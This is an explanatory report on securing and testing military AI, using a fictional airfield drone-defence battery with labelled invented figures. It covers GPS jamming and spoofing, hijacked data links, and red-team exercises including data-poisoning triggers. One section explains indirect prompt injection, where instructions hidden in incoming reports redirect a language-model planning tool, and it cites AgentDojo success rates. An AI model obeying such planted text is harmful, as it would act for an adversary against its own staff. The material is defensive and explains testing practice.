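Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an enemy can block them with noise (jamming) or imitate them with false signals (spoofing).

The clearest field evidence comes from Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell fell from about 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. That estimate includes losses from all causes, so it does not measure how often jamming succeeds.

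Jamming is usually more obvious than spoofing because nearby receivers lose the signal together. At the airfield, the best clue to spoofing might be several scouts reporting the same sudden shift while radar shows them flying straight.

An inertial unit can track a vehicle's position by measuring acceleration and rotation, without an outside signal, but its errors accumulate. A unit that misjudges speed by half a metre per second would be 300 metres out after ten minutes. Cameras can correct these errors by recognising terrain. DARPA's RACER vehicles drove off-road without GPS or a prepared route in demonstrations with Army and Marine Corps units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Vehicles that navigate without GPS are less vulnerable to jamming but depend more on cameras and other sensors, which an enemy can also deceive.

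### Denied and hijacked data links

A radio link carries commands to a vehicle and pictures back to its operator. An enemy can jam the link, listen to it or send false messages over it. *DASH* (2025), a study of teams of people and ground robots, assumes that threats to the robots' wireless links include false sensor data and hidden control channels, though it did not observe such attacks in combat. In 2009 US officials acknowledged that Iraqi militants had intercepted video from American Predator drones, reportedly with commercial software that cost about $26.

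Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have used drones that communicate through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot disrupt. The spool adds weight, its length limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Cryptographic authentication, which lets a drone reject commands from anyone without the right key, protects against false messages but not against jamming. It can also cause a drone with an outdated key to reject its own operator's commands. Designers must decide in advance what a vehicle does if it loses its link.

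A sudden rise in noise across many frequencies suggests jamming. Hijacking leaves a command in the vehicle's log that the operator's console never sent. This evidence helps during a mission only if someone quickly compares the vehicle's log with the console's.

### Hostile text in planning tools

The airfield's staff might use a language model to read incoming reports and recommend when to switch the battery to supervised mode. An enemy could then hide an instruction in one of those reports, an attack NIST calls indirect prompt injection. The model receives the staff's instructions and the enemy's words as parts of the same text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

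In AgentDojo, a 2024 test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of attempts against the best agents. Adding a separate program to detect them reduced the success rate to 8 percent. The models tested are now old and the tasks were civilian, so neither rate can be used to predict how a current military tool would perform.

A tester also needs to know how far a failed attack got. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which used AgentDojo's tasks, recommends measuring how far planted text redirects an agent's sequence of actions, as well as whether the attack reaches its goal. If a planted instruction led the planning tool to open the battery's control settings but the tool changed nothing, a pass-or-fail test would count that as a success for the defence.

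The usual sign of manipulation is an action in the tool's log that no staff requested. The strongest defence is to prevent any tool that reads outside text from changing anything important. Staff would then have to make those changes themselves, losing some of the speed the tool was supposed to provide, and a false recommendation could still mislead them.

### What GARD achieved and SABER has published

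DARPA's first large program on these attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. Its public products include the Armory platform for testing defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and the *APRICOT* photographs. A DARPA official said that some GARD tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Funding ended after fiscal year 2024. DARPA has not published figures on how well the tools protect any weapon in service.

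Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), attacks complete systems. The 24-month plan has one series of exercises against an autonomous ground vehicle and another against a drone. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the program does not cover language models or improvements to the defenders' systems. The attackers will share what they learn with the defenders.

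Bastian's slides define the effectiveness of an attack as:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, both expressed on a common scale, and the weights add up to one. The aim is to raise *R* by 40 percent over the series of exercises.

The formula can score a useless attack above an effective one. Suppose an attack slows the ground vehicle from 10 metres per second to 4, so *P* is 0.4, and its time and cost scores are both 0.5. With equal weights, *R* is about 2.1. An attack that has no effect has a *P* of 1, but if its time and cost scores are both 0.05, *R* is about 2.7. Giving damage a much larger weight would help, but reporting the three quantities separately would be clearer.

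DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results. Publications from the program need its approval, so the public may never see the most important findings.

### Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

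Sceptics can point out that researchers usually control the data and know how the model works internally, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges. An enemy may have neither advantage, and the target may move, turn or disappear into fog. Woo and Lee's results support this objection, since the best arrangement in simulation was not the best outdoors. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

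An enemy does not need a sophisticated attack if a crude one works. Jamming made most Excalibur shells miss, and wooden decoy launchers drew real missiles. These cases are strong evidence that deception works in war, but weak evidence that it works against learned models, because Excalibur navigates without one and people probably chose to fire at the decoys. Tyres placed on bombers come closest to evidence about learned models because a model had difficulty with them, but that doesn't show that they ever saved a bomber.

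A program office should test cheap deception first, because an enemy can try decoys, paint and jamming without knowing anything about the classifier. More elaborate attacks still need testing, because an enemy who captures a battery or steals its software gains much of the access that researchers have. The sceptics' case also gives no reason to trust results from tests without adversary interference. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that such results provide no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is active.

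### Planning a red-team exercise at the airfield

A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to test it. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that traditional cybersecurity teams often lack expertise in machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates. The battery's red team needs both kinds of specialist, along with people who understand radio interference and air defence.

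The team should start with the harm it wants to cause. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) contrasts red teams that look for ways around security controls with those that try to produce the system's most harmful behaviour. The second approach suits the battery because its hazard table already lists those behaviours, including launching at a friendly aircraft and running out of interceptors.

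Before the exercise, the red team and the battery's owner agree in writing on:

- the harms that the team will try to cause and how they will measure them;
- the equipment, information and time that the team will have;
- the safety rules, including simulated launches, closed airspace and permission to transmit;
- the person who can stop the exercise.

The team works on a separate copy of the battery's software, so no planted trigger can reach the real one. *AI Integrity* recommends giving attackers full access in early rounds and taking advantages away later. Attackers with full access find more weaknesses in a short time, and the later rounds show which of those weaknesses an outsider could exploit. SABER similarly plans several levels of access, in events lasting at least seven days.

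Red-teaming for data poisoning needs a different procedure. With a small classifier, the red team can plant a known trigger in a copy of the training images, have the developers retrain the model on that copy, and see whether the developers find the trigger. *AI Integrity* expresses uncertainty about how to red-team attacks on the earliest stage of a language model's training.

The first day should provide a baseline without attacks. The invented results below show what a week might produce:

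| Attack | Measure | No attack | Attackers with full access | Attackers with no inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on attack drones | Drones missed in 100 flights | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Cheap decoys before the main attack | Interceptors left out of 24 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| False position signals | Simulated launches at scouts in 200 flights | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Interference with the stop signal | Longest delay before launches stop | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

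The decoys are the most urgent problem, because even attackers without inside knowledge used them to exhaust 18 of the 24 interceptors. The pattern poses almost no threat without that knowledge, but the 40 misses show what could happen after the enemy captures a battery. Two launches at scouts are too few to establish a rate, but they prove that false positions can lead to a launch that the battery's safety constraint forbids.

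For each successful attack, the report should describe the conditions, the attackers' access, the time and money they spent, and what the operator saw. If the operator's screen looked normal while the battery fired at decoys, the report should list the missing warning as a separate finding. It should also list the attacks that the team did not try, because a failed attack shows only that this team could not make it work in the time available.

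Each finding then needs a named person to fix it and a date for repeating the attack. Otherwise, it may go unused, as Patriot's pre-war test results did.

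## Cybersecurity approval, updates and incident reporting

Fixing what a red team finds usually means changing software, and a military system may run only if an official has formally accepted its cybersecurity risk by granting an authorisation to operate. This authorisation is separate from the safety approvals, so an official can accept the risk of an intruder getting into the airfield battery without assessing how often the classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone. A single software update can invalidate both the authorisation and the safety approvals.

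### Approval by checklist

For years American programs obtained this permission through the Risk Management Framework, set out in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). A program office rates the system by how much damage a breach would do, then selects and implements security controls from a standard catalogue. Controls are safeguards such as encrypting a radio link or locking an account after several wrong passwords. Assessors check the controls, an authorising official accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and the office then monitors the system. An authorisation typically lasted up to three years.

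A completed checklist shows that safeguards exist but doesn't prove that they keep intruders out. In October 2018, the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a weapon in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another weapon properly limited what each type of user could do, but it sent data internally without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. The audit is too old to show how easily testers could break into weapons today.

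### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases. The department said the old framework's "static checklists" and manual processes left systems vulnerable and slowed the delivery of new ones. The table matches the phases to the old framework's steps, using *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the Pentagon's chief information officer. The last column applies each phase to the battery's classifier.

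| Phase | Old steps | Purpose | Work on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | Build security into the architecture | Decide who may add training pictures |
| Build | Implement | Carry out the design as the system reaches initial operating capability | Sign each model file and record its training data |
| Test | Assess | Validate and stress the system before full operating capability | Attack a copy of the classifier and the tools that build it |
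| Onboard | Authorise | Switch on automated monitoring at deployment | Confirm that the battery loads only approved files |
| Operations | Monitor | Detect threats and respond to them quickly | Watch for rejected files and unusual scores |

The construct keeps every step of the Risk Management Framework but groups them into new phases, so Sivesind (2025) overstates the change in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* by describing the construct as a replacement. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee was still calling for a standard Risk Management Framework process across the services, so a program office should expect to encounter both sets of terms.

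A weapon reaches initial operating capability, the point at which a first unit can use it, during the build phase, before the comprehensive tests and the old authorisation step that follows them. Before handing over a battery, a program office should get a written ruling on what the first unit may do with it until the tests and authorisation are complete.

### Continuous authorisation

One of the construct's aims is to make authorisation permanent instead of renewing it every few years. Under continuous authorisation, an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software. That approval covers each new version that passes through the same process, which is usually a pipeline of automated steps that turn source code into a tested product.

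The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, describes the evidence a pipeline must produce. All software on the department's networks and systems needs machine-readable proof of its components, security and build integrity. A software bill of materials lists the components, and the build records show where the software came from and that nobody altered it on the way.

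An intruder who controls the pipeline could give malicious software perfect records. The instruction therefore classifies pipelines as critical infrastructure and extends adversarial testing to build scripts and source code repositories. It also requires periodic tests by independent government teams. For open-source components, reviewers must distinguish projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or small groups. Such a review might have drawn attention to XZ Utils and its overstretched maintainer before the backdoor appeared.

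Authorising officials must accept one another's standard evidence, a practice called reciprocity. This suits a compression tool, which works the same way at every base. A second airfield can also reuse the proof that nobody altered the battery's model file, but it needs its own evidence that the model recognises the local aircraft.

The instruction exempts software funded as research or prototyping until it enters acquisition or operational use. Developers of a prototype classifier could collect training pictures for years under looser rules and might then be unable to trace where the pictures came from.

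### Controls for training data and model files

The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and incident planning as ways to survive a cyberattack. These measures help protect the battery's computers, but they don't stop a painted pattern from fooling the classifier or an enemy from flying oddly marked drones past the cameras while crews collect training pictures.

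Other documents adapt the standard controls to AI. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of "overlays", which are ready-made adjustments to its control catalogue for particular kinds of system. One would cover predictive AI, the category that includes the battery's classifier. Others would cover generative AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide similarly adapts controls for military approvals. "Tailoring" means adding, dropping or adjusting controls to suit one system. An authorising official still has to decide whether the resulting set of controls is adequate.

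In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI models and a framework of security requirements for the companies that supply them. The risks include poisoned data, tampering and theft.

At the airfield, controlling training data would mean that only named people could add or relabel pictures, every picture had a documented source, and a log recorded each change. Model files need the same protection as the launch software and also need to stay secret. In the invented red-team exercise, painted patterns hid far more drones when the attackers had full access to the classifier, and a stolen model file would give an enemy much of that advantage. Changing the passwords after a theft would not help, and patterns designed against the stolen model might still work on a retrained one.

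Much of the AI section in the September instruction covers AI that writes software. Developers remain accountable for AI-generated code, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers may not enter non-public code into generative AI tools that the department has not approved. They may use approved tools on the department's own software only if the tools' makers followed the tailoring guide.

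The approval rule clearly covers the battery's stop control, but it does not limit how much code one person may approve in a day. If a coding tool produces 5,000 lines overnight, the reviewer is in much the same position as the operator facing twelve drones.

Software teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers the coding tool and the test pictures, but perhaps not the pictures used to train the classifier. A program office should record those too, so that it can trace which models were trained on a poisoned batch. The instruction also requires the responsible organisation to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, meet them before deployment and monitor them in operation.

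Planning tools built on language models may get their own rules. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of that year's defence bill, would require security standards for AI agents by December 2027. The standards would cover what an agent may access, what it may do, and how staff contain it after a compromise.

### One update to the classifier

Suppose the enemy introduces a new attack drone, and the battery's classifier misclassifies it as a bird 40% of the time. The numbers in this example are again invented.

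Until a new model is ready, the commander could give the crew some protection by ordering operators to examine any "bird" that flies in a straight line at 50 metres per second. Security engineers call such a stopgap a compensating control. The U.S. Senate bill would require guidance on these controls for systems that nobody can patch immediately. It would also expand the Pentagon's definition of a vulnerability to include behavioural flaws in AI, which may require retraining to fix.

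Crews then send in 600 pictures of the new drone, and two people label each one independently. The developers train version 8 on the whole collection and test that model, since a backdoor may appear only when all the data is combined.

The pipeline computes a fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Two authorised people sign the fingerprint with a secret key kept off the network, and the battery rejects any file without a valid signature. The signed package should also contain the launch threshold and the software that prepares the camera images, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.9 from the old one.

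Testers then run regression tests, which check whether the update has broken anything that used to work. They run the old and new versions on the same labelled pictures, using the battery's own processor because shrinking a model to fit field hardware can change its scores.

| Test pictures | Number | Errors by version 7 | Errors by version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack drone | 500 | 200 | 30 |
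| Older attack drones | 1,000 | 50 | 52 |
| All friendly aircraft | 2,000 | 20 | 18 |
| One type of friendly helicopter, from the front at dusk | 100 | 1 | 9 |

The cases in the last row are also counted in the row above it. Version 8 makes fewer errors on friendly aircraft overall, so it would pass a test of the total. It fails because it is nine times as likely to mistake that helicopter for an attack drone. The developers add more pictures of the helicopter and produce version 9, which makes one error in that group and misses 35 of the 500 new drones.

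A safety engineer from outside the development team then decides whether the update needs a new safety review, by asking:

- Has the error rate risen for any group of friendly aircraft or civilian objects?
- Does the update change when the battery may launch, or how someone stops it?
- Does it add a data source, a supplier or a network connection?
- Will crews use the battery in conditions or against targets that the tests did not cover?

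If every answer is no, the existing approval can cover the update. Otherwise, the engineers have to go back to the hazard table, and if the mission or target has changed, the battery may also no longer qualify for its exemption from senior review. The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would have testers look for new "operating states" after a change and test each one. That would catch an added launch mode but not the fault in version 8, which has the same modes as version 7. For a retrained model, the requirement that matters is the bill's broader one, to confirm that no change has degraded a critical safety feature.

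Version 9 goes out in stages. For three nights it runs beside version 7 at one airfield, scoring the same tracks without being able to launch. It then controls one battery in approval mode, moves to supervised mode, and finally goes to the other bases. Before each stage, the team writes down what result would halt the release. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers without such stages, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The drawback of staging is that the last base to receive version 9 keeps missing 40 of every 100 new drones until the update arrives.

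The battery keeps version 7 in storage so that the crew can return to it, which is called a rollback. The September instruction lists rollback and recovery among the minimum security requirements for software. Crews need to practise rollbacks and know when not to try one. If switching versions took as long as restarting Patriot (60 to 90 seconds), it would use up most of the time between the radar first detecting a drone and the drone reaching the fence.

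Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so an intruder could reinstall one that has a known weakness. The battery should therefore accept only versions on a current approved list. Returning to version 7 also restores that version's blind spot, so the crew has to resume checking fast, straight-flying objects classified as birds.

### Weekly updates in wartime

In war, delaying an update can do more harm than releasing a flawed one. If twelve of the new drones attack every night, version 7 lets about 34 a week pass without launching at them, and version 9 about 6. A three-month approval process would therefore let through about 360 more drones than an immediate release. An enemy can also adapt well within three months, as Russian jamming ruined Excalibur's accuracy in six weeks. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud strike.

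Frequent releases also create more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose one update in 50 contains a serious fault that the tests miss. Weekly updates would put about one such fault into service every year, and quarterly updates about one every 12 years. Small changes to ordinary code are easier to check and undo, as supporters of frequent releases argue, because a reviewer can read the altered lines. But retraining on 600 pictures can move errors anywhere, as happened with version 8. Weekly updates would also give a compromised supplier a faster route to the battery. Operators who get a slightly different machine every week may never learn what mistakes to expect from it.

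Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway can keep up with systems that depend on changing data and models. The September instruction makes that pathway the preferred one for all software acquisition. It also tells organisations to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level and to treat tests as continuous activities, "not final gates". The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, so independent testers may be in short supply.

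How quickly updates are released should depend on what they change. Weekly releases of a retrained classifier are defensible if the launch rules, modes and stop control stay the same, independent testers keep the images used for regression testing, and every base can return to an earlier version. Changes to the launch rules or stop control should wait for a full hazard review. In an emergency, a commander might accept a version that has passed only a shortened test, but the acceptance should name the commander and expire after a few days.

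### Monitoring after fielding

An approval can become outdated even if nobody changes the software, because the enemy, the weather and local air traffic change. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends testing after acceptance. Between tests, crews and engineers rely on monitoring.

Network defenders usually watch for signs of intrusion, such as rejected files and unexpected connections. Safety engineers need different data, including the share of tracks classified as attack drones, disagreements between camera and radar, and the number of launches that operators stop. An attack on the classifier might appear only in the safety data, so each group should be able to see the other's alerts. If operators stopped two launches in 100 last month and six in 100 this month, either the classifier has got worse or the crew has become more cautious, and someone has to look at the recorded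 pictures to find out which.

The U.S. Senate bill would require a system for monitoring changes in a covered weapon's environment, data inputs and use to be in place before the weapon is fielded. It would also require annual briefings on whether the Pentagon can monitor its AI systems in real time for manipulation and malfunction. Such monitoring still seems to be unusual on weapons. The fiscal 2026 defence act set up a demonstration of near real-time monitoring. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed adding at least three weapons platforms to it, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

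Jamming may cut the battery's link during an attack, so the battery has to store its records and send them later. The crew must also be willing to leave the recorder on. American Patriot commanders were unwilling to do so in 1991. Designers can encourage this by showing in tests that a failed recorder cannot interrupt a launch.

### Near misses and the proposed repository

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. By the battery's figures, an operator with enough time catches nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes. So for every ten friendly aircraft that wrongly score above 0.9, investigators who study near misses as well as shootdowns would have ten cases to learn from instead of one.

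Operators may be reluctant to report near misses, particularly if they nearly let the launch go ahead. The U.S. Senate bill would require a way for operators to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. Civil aviation offers a model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which removes names, rather than to the regulator that can punish them. Voluntary reports reveal kinds of failure but are a poor measure of how often each occurs, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

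The battery should therefore also log every track that scores above 0.9, so staff can compare the log with flight records and find the friendly aircraft. This would uncover near misses that the operator has no time to notice during a heavy attack.

The Senate committee's text would create a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An odd launch at one base may look like bad luck, but similar reports from three bases would suggest a fault in the model. The House has proposed a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. MeriTalk says the programme would include fixing problems as well as tracking them. That addition is important because findings can go unused, as Patriot's pre-war test results did.

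Neither proposal binds a program office unless it becomes law. The Senate bill failed a procedural vote on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

The Senate text also has a serious gap, because its exemption for supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks extends to its duties on monitoring, engagement records and operators' reports. None of these duties would apply to the airfield battery. If the repository had the same exemption, it would also leave out many air defence weapons, such as Patriot.

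A list of the ways American weapons fail would be valuable to an enemy, so much of the repository would have to be secret. Crews and contractors without access would depend on shorter warnings, which can easily omit important details, as the 1991 warning about Patriot's "very long run times" did.

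## Testing and how much evidence is enough

Testers try to find a weapon's faults before it enters service, rather than learn about them later from incident reports. They have to decide how many trials without a failure would justify trusting the weapon. They often need more than any test range can supply, so much of their skill is in choosing which trials to run.

### From the model alone to real users

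Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building a system, and show them what to fix. Operational tests put the system in the hands of ordinary users in realistic conditions, to find out whether it will work in combat. The Department of Defense guidebook offers advice on developmental tests of autonomous systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Between them they cover five stages, shown here for the fictional airfield battery:

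| Stage | Test of the battery | Fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The classifier scores labelled pictures it has never seen | It mistakes one type of helicopter for an attack drone |
| Model in the system | The classifier runs on the battery's own cameras and computer | Scores arrive too late for a launch |
| Simulation | The battery's software fights thousands of simulated attacks | Some mixes of drones exhaust the interceptors |
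| Mixed live and simulated trials | A real operator faces simulated drones while real scouts fly past | The operator stops the wrong launch |
| Operational test | An ordinary crew defends the base in an exercise | The crew misreads the display when tired |

The manual separates the data used to develop and test a model into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on a second, and measure the finished version on a third, which they share with the testers. Developers never see the fourth, the independent test set, which shares no items with the other three and includes conditions unlike those in training. If there were no independent set, developers could keep adjusting a model until it did well on the test pictures, even without training on them.

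Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce a different model each time. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good test result for one model file would hold for another trained in the same way.

Once the model is in the system, testers run it on the battery's own processor, as they do in regression tests after an update. The guidebook recommends this to check that decisions arrive in time. The battery has 40 seconds between its first score and its last useful launch. A classifier that took five seconds per picture would use an eighth of that time on a single track.

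Trials that mix real and simulated elements are called "live, virtual and constructive" testing. Live elements are real equipment in a real place, virtual elements are simulated equipment operated by real people, and constructive elements simulate both the equipment and the people. At the airfield, a real helicopter could fly past while the operator's screen showed twelve simulated attack drones and the battery made simulated launches. The trial would reveal a mistaken launch at the helicopter without endangering its pilot.

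The manual directs operational testers to examine whether users can predict the system's actions, notice when it is outside the conditions it was built for, and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers also record how often the system performs unintended tasks. Related survivability tests must include data poisoning and evasion attacks, which a red team carries out.

These stages form a loop. Testers first run large, cheap batches of simulated trials to find where the system starts to fail, then run expensive live trials under those conditions. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, the guidebook advises testers to look for a flaw in the simulation, fix it and repeat the batch.

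The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the Pentagon considers its procedures for testing them immature. It would cover the battery's classifier, but not a scheduler that learned from rewards or a planning tool built on a language model.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose each trial sends a friendly aircraft past the battery, which is in supervised mode with launches simulated. The battery fails a trial if it launches at the aircraft. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all of *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

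Testers want a battery with an unacceptable failure rate to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level *C*, such as 0.95, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence and a rate of 1 in 100:

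ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.9957 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1

Testers round this up to 299. Other rates need far more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

A convenient shortcut for 95 percent confidence is to divide three by the failure rate.

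According to the battery's figures, the classifier and an attentive operator together let through one wrong launch in 1,000, while the classifier alone lets through one in 100. If designers remove the operator, they need 2,995 trials without a wrong launch to show with 95% confidence that the system still meets the old rate. At 20 flights a day, that takes about 150 days. Military Standard 882E reserves its "improbable" level for hazards with a probability below one in a million, and showing that the rate per flight is that low would take about 410 years at the same pace.

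Completing 299 trials without a failure does not prove that a battery's failure rate is below 1 in 100, since a battery with exactly that rate would still pass about 5 percent of the time. The test can also reject good systems. A battery with a failure rate of 1 in 200, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing.

Testers can also choose a plan that allows one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, but they have to choose it before they start. A team that extends the test whenever the results look bad, or fixes a fault and still counts the earlier successes, can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

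Earlier evidence can reduce the number of live trials needed. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine prior knowledge with new results. If testers judge that their simulations provide as much evidence as 200 failure-free live trials, they need only 99 more to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. The weakness is that testers may overestimate the simulations, which would make a small live test look like a large one.

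### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that trials are independent, and successive video frames are far from independent. If 3,000 pictures come from 30 flights and the classifier gets each flight either entirely right or entirely wrong, the testers have only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

Estimating a failure rate from tests also assumes that conditions occur in the same proportions in testing as in use. Suppose the classifier wrongly fires at one type of helicopter in 1 of every 10 head-on approaches at dusk, and makes no other mistakes. If such approaches make up 1 percent of test flights, its failure rate in testing is 1 in 1,000. At a base where they make up half of all flights, the rate is 1 in 20.

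The battery must also stay the same throughout the trials. Retraining produces a new model, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero. Regression tests on stored images can show that an update has done no obvious damage, but a program office that releases weekly updates cannot fly 2,995 live trials for each one.

An adaptive enemy violates the assumptions more than any of these. The formula averages over conditions that arise by chance, but an enemy looks for the condition in which the battery performs worst and then repeats it. Two thousand successful interceptions of ordinary drones are weak evidence that the battery can stop a drone painted to defeat the classifier. For deliberate attacks, the worst failure a red team caused is more useful than an average failure rate.

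### Making each trial count

A designed experiment varies several conditions together according to a plan. Suppose testers want to cover three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, three directions of approach and three types of friendly aircraft. There are 81 combinations, but nine are enough to include every pair of conditions:

| Flight | Light | Weather | Approach | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
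| 1 | Day | Clear | Front | Helicopter |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Side | Scout |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Rear | Transport plane |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Side | Transport plane |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Rear | Helicopter |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Front | Scout |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Rear | Scout |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Front | Transport plane |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Side | Helicopter |

This plan would quickly expose a problem with helicopters in rain, for example. It would miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as a helicopter approaching from the front at dusk. A plan of 27 combinations can cover every set of three conditions. Flying each combination 11 times takes 297 flights and has a 69 percent chance of exposing a fault that occurs on one in ten such approaches. If testers instead flew 297 ordinary flights, and 1 percent of them included such an approach, the chance would be 26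 percent.

The flights then no longer reflect normal traffic, so testers estimating the overall failure rate have to weight each result by how often its conditions occur at the base.

Testers can vary far more in simulation. In automatic domain randomisation, a technique borrowed from the training of learned models, a program generates scenarios by changing the surroundings, such as light and terrain, and the system itself, such as the amount of sensor noise. People still choose the ranges, so no scenario will contain snow unless someone allows for it.

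Boundary search uses each result to choose the next trial. Suppose a simulated helicopter scores 0.95 when it flies straight at the camera and 0.3 when it flies 40 degrees off that line. The search tries 20 degrees, then 10 or 30 depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap. If the score crosses 0.9 only once, the search finds the crossing to within one degree in six trials. Testers can then fly a real helicopter at that angle, where a small error in the simulation would matter most.

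### Checking the simulation

A simulation can be wrong, so testers have to check it against live results. They should write down the simulation's predictions, then fly the same conditions and compare. According to the guidebook, the comparison should cover the variation in the results as well as their average. For example, friendly helicopters might score 0.3 on average both in simulation and in the air. But if the highest simulated score is 0.45 and the highest live score is 0.92, the simulation has failed to predict a score high enough to make the battery launch.

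The guidebook recommends using government-owned simulations, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests, and running the weapon's actual software where practical. That software can limit the speed of testing because some decision programs work properly only at normal speed. Running them faster to fit in more scenarios can make the results unrealistic.

A simulation that matches live flights in one set of conditions may still be wrong in others. Live flights in clear weather cannot confirm its model of fog, and peacetime flights cannot confirm its model of enemy behavior. Running more scenarios doesn't help with an error they all share. For example, if the simulation omits camera glare, even three million successful runs provide no evidence about how the system handles it.

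### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. They were part of Air Combat Evolution, a program that DARPA began in 2019. In simulated dogfights in August 2020, the winning AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot, according to DARPA (2023).

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the controllers learned from "billions" of simulated fights that rewarded good moves. The simulations at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so a controller could have won with a turn that would have broken a real aircraft. The team added those rules before the live flights.

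Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. The aircraft then fought mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose encounters. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

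The accounts differ on some details. Kohler gives 21 as the total number of flights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights and gives the speed as Mach 2. The dogfight results are classified.

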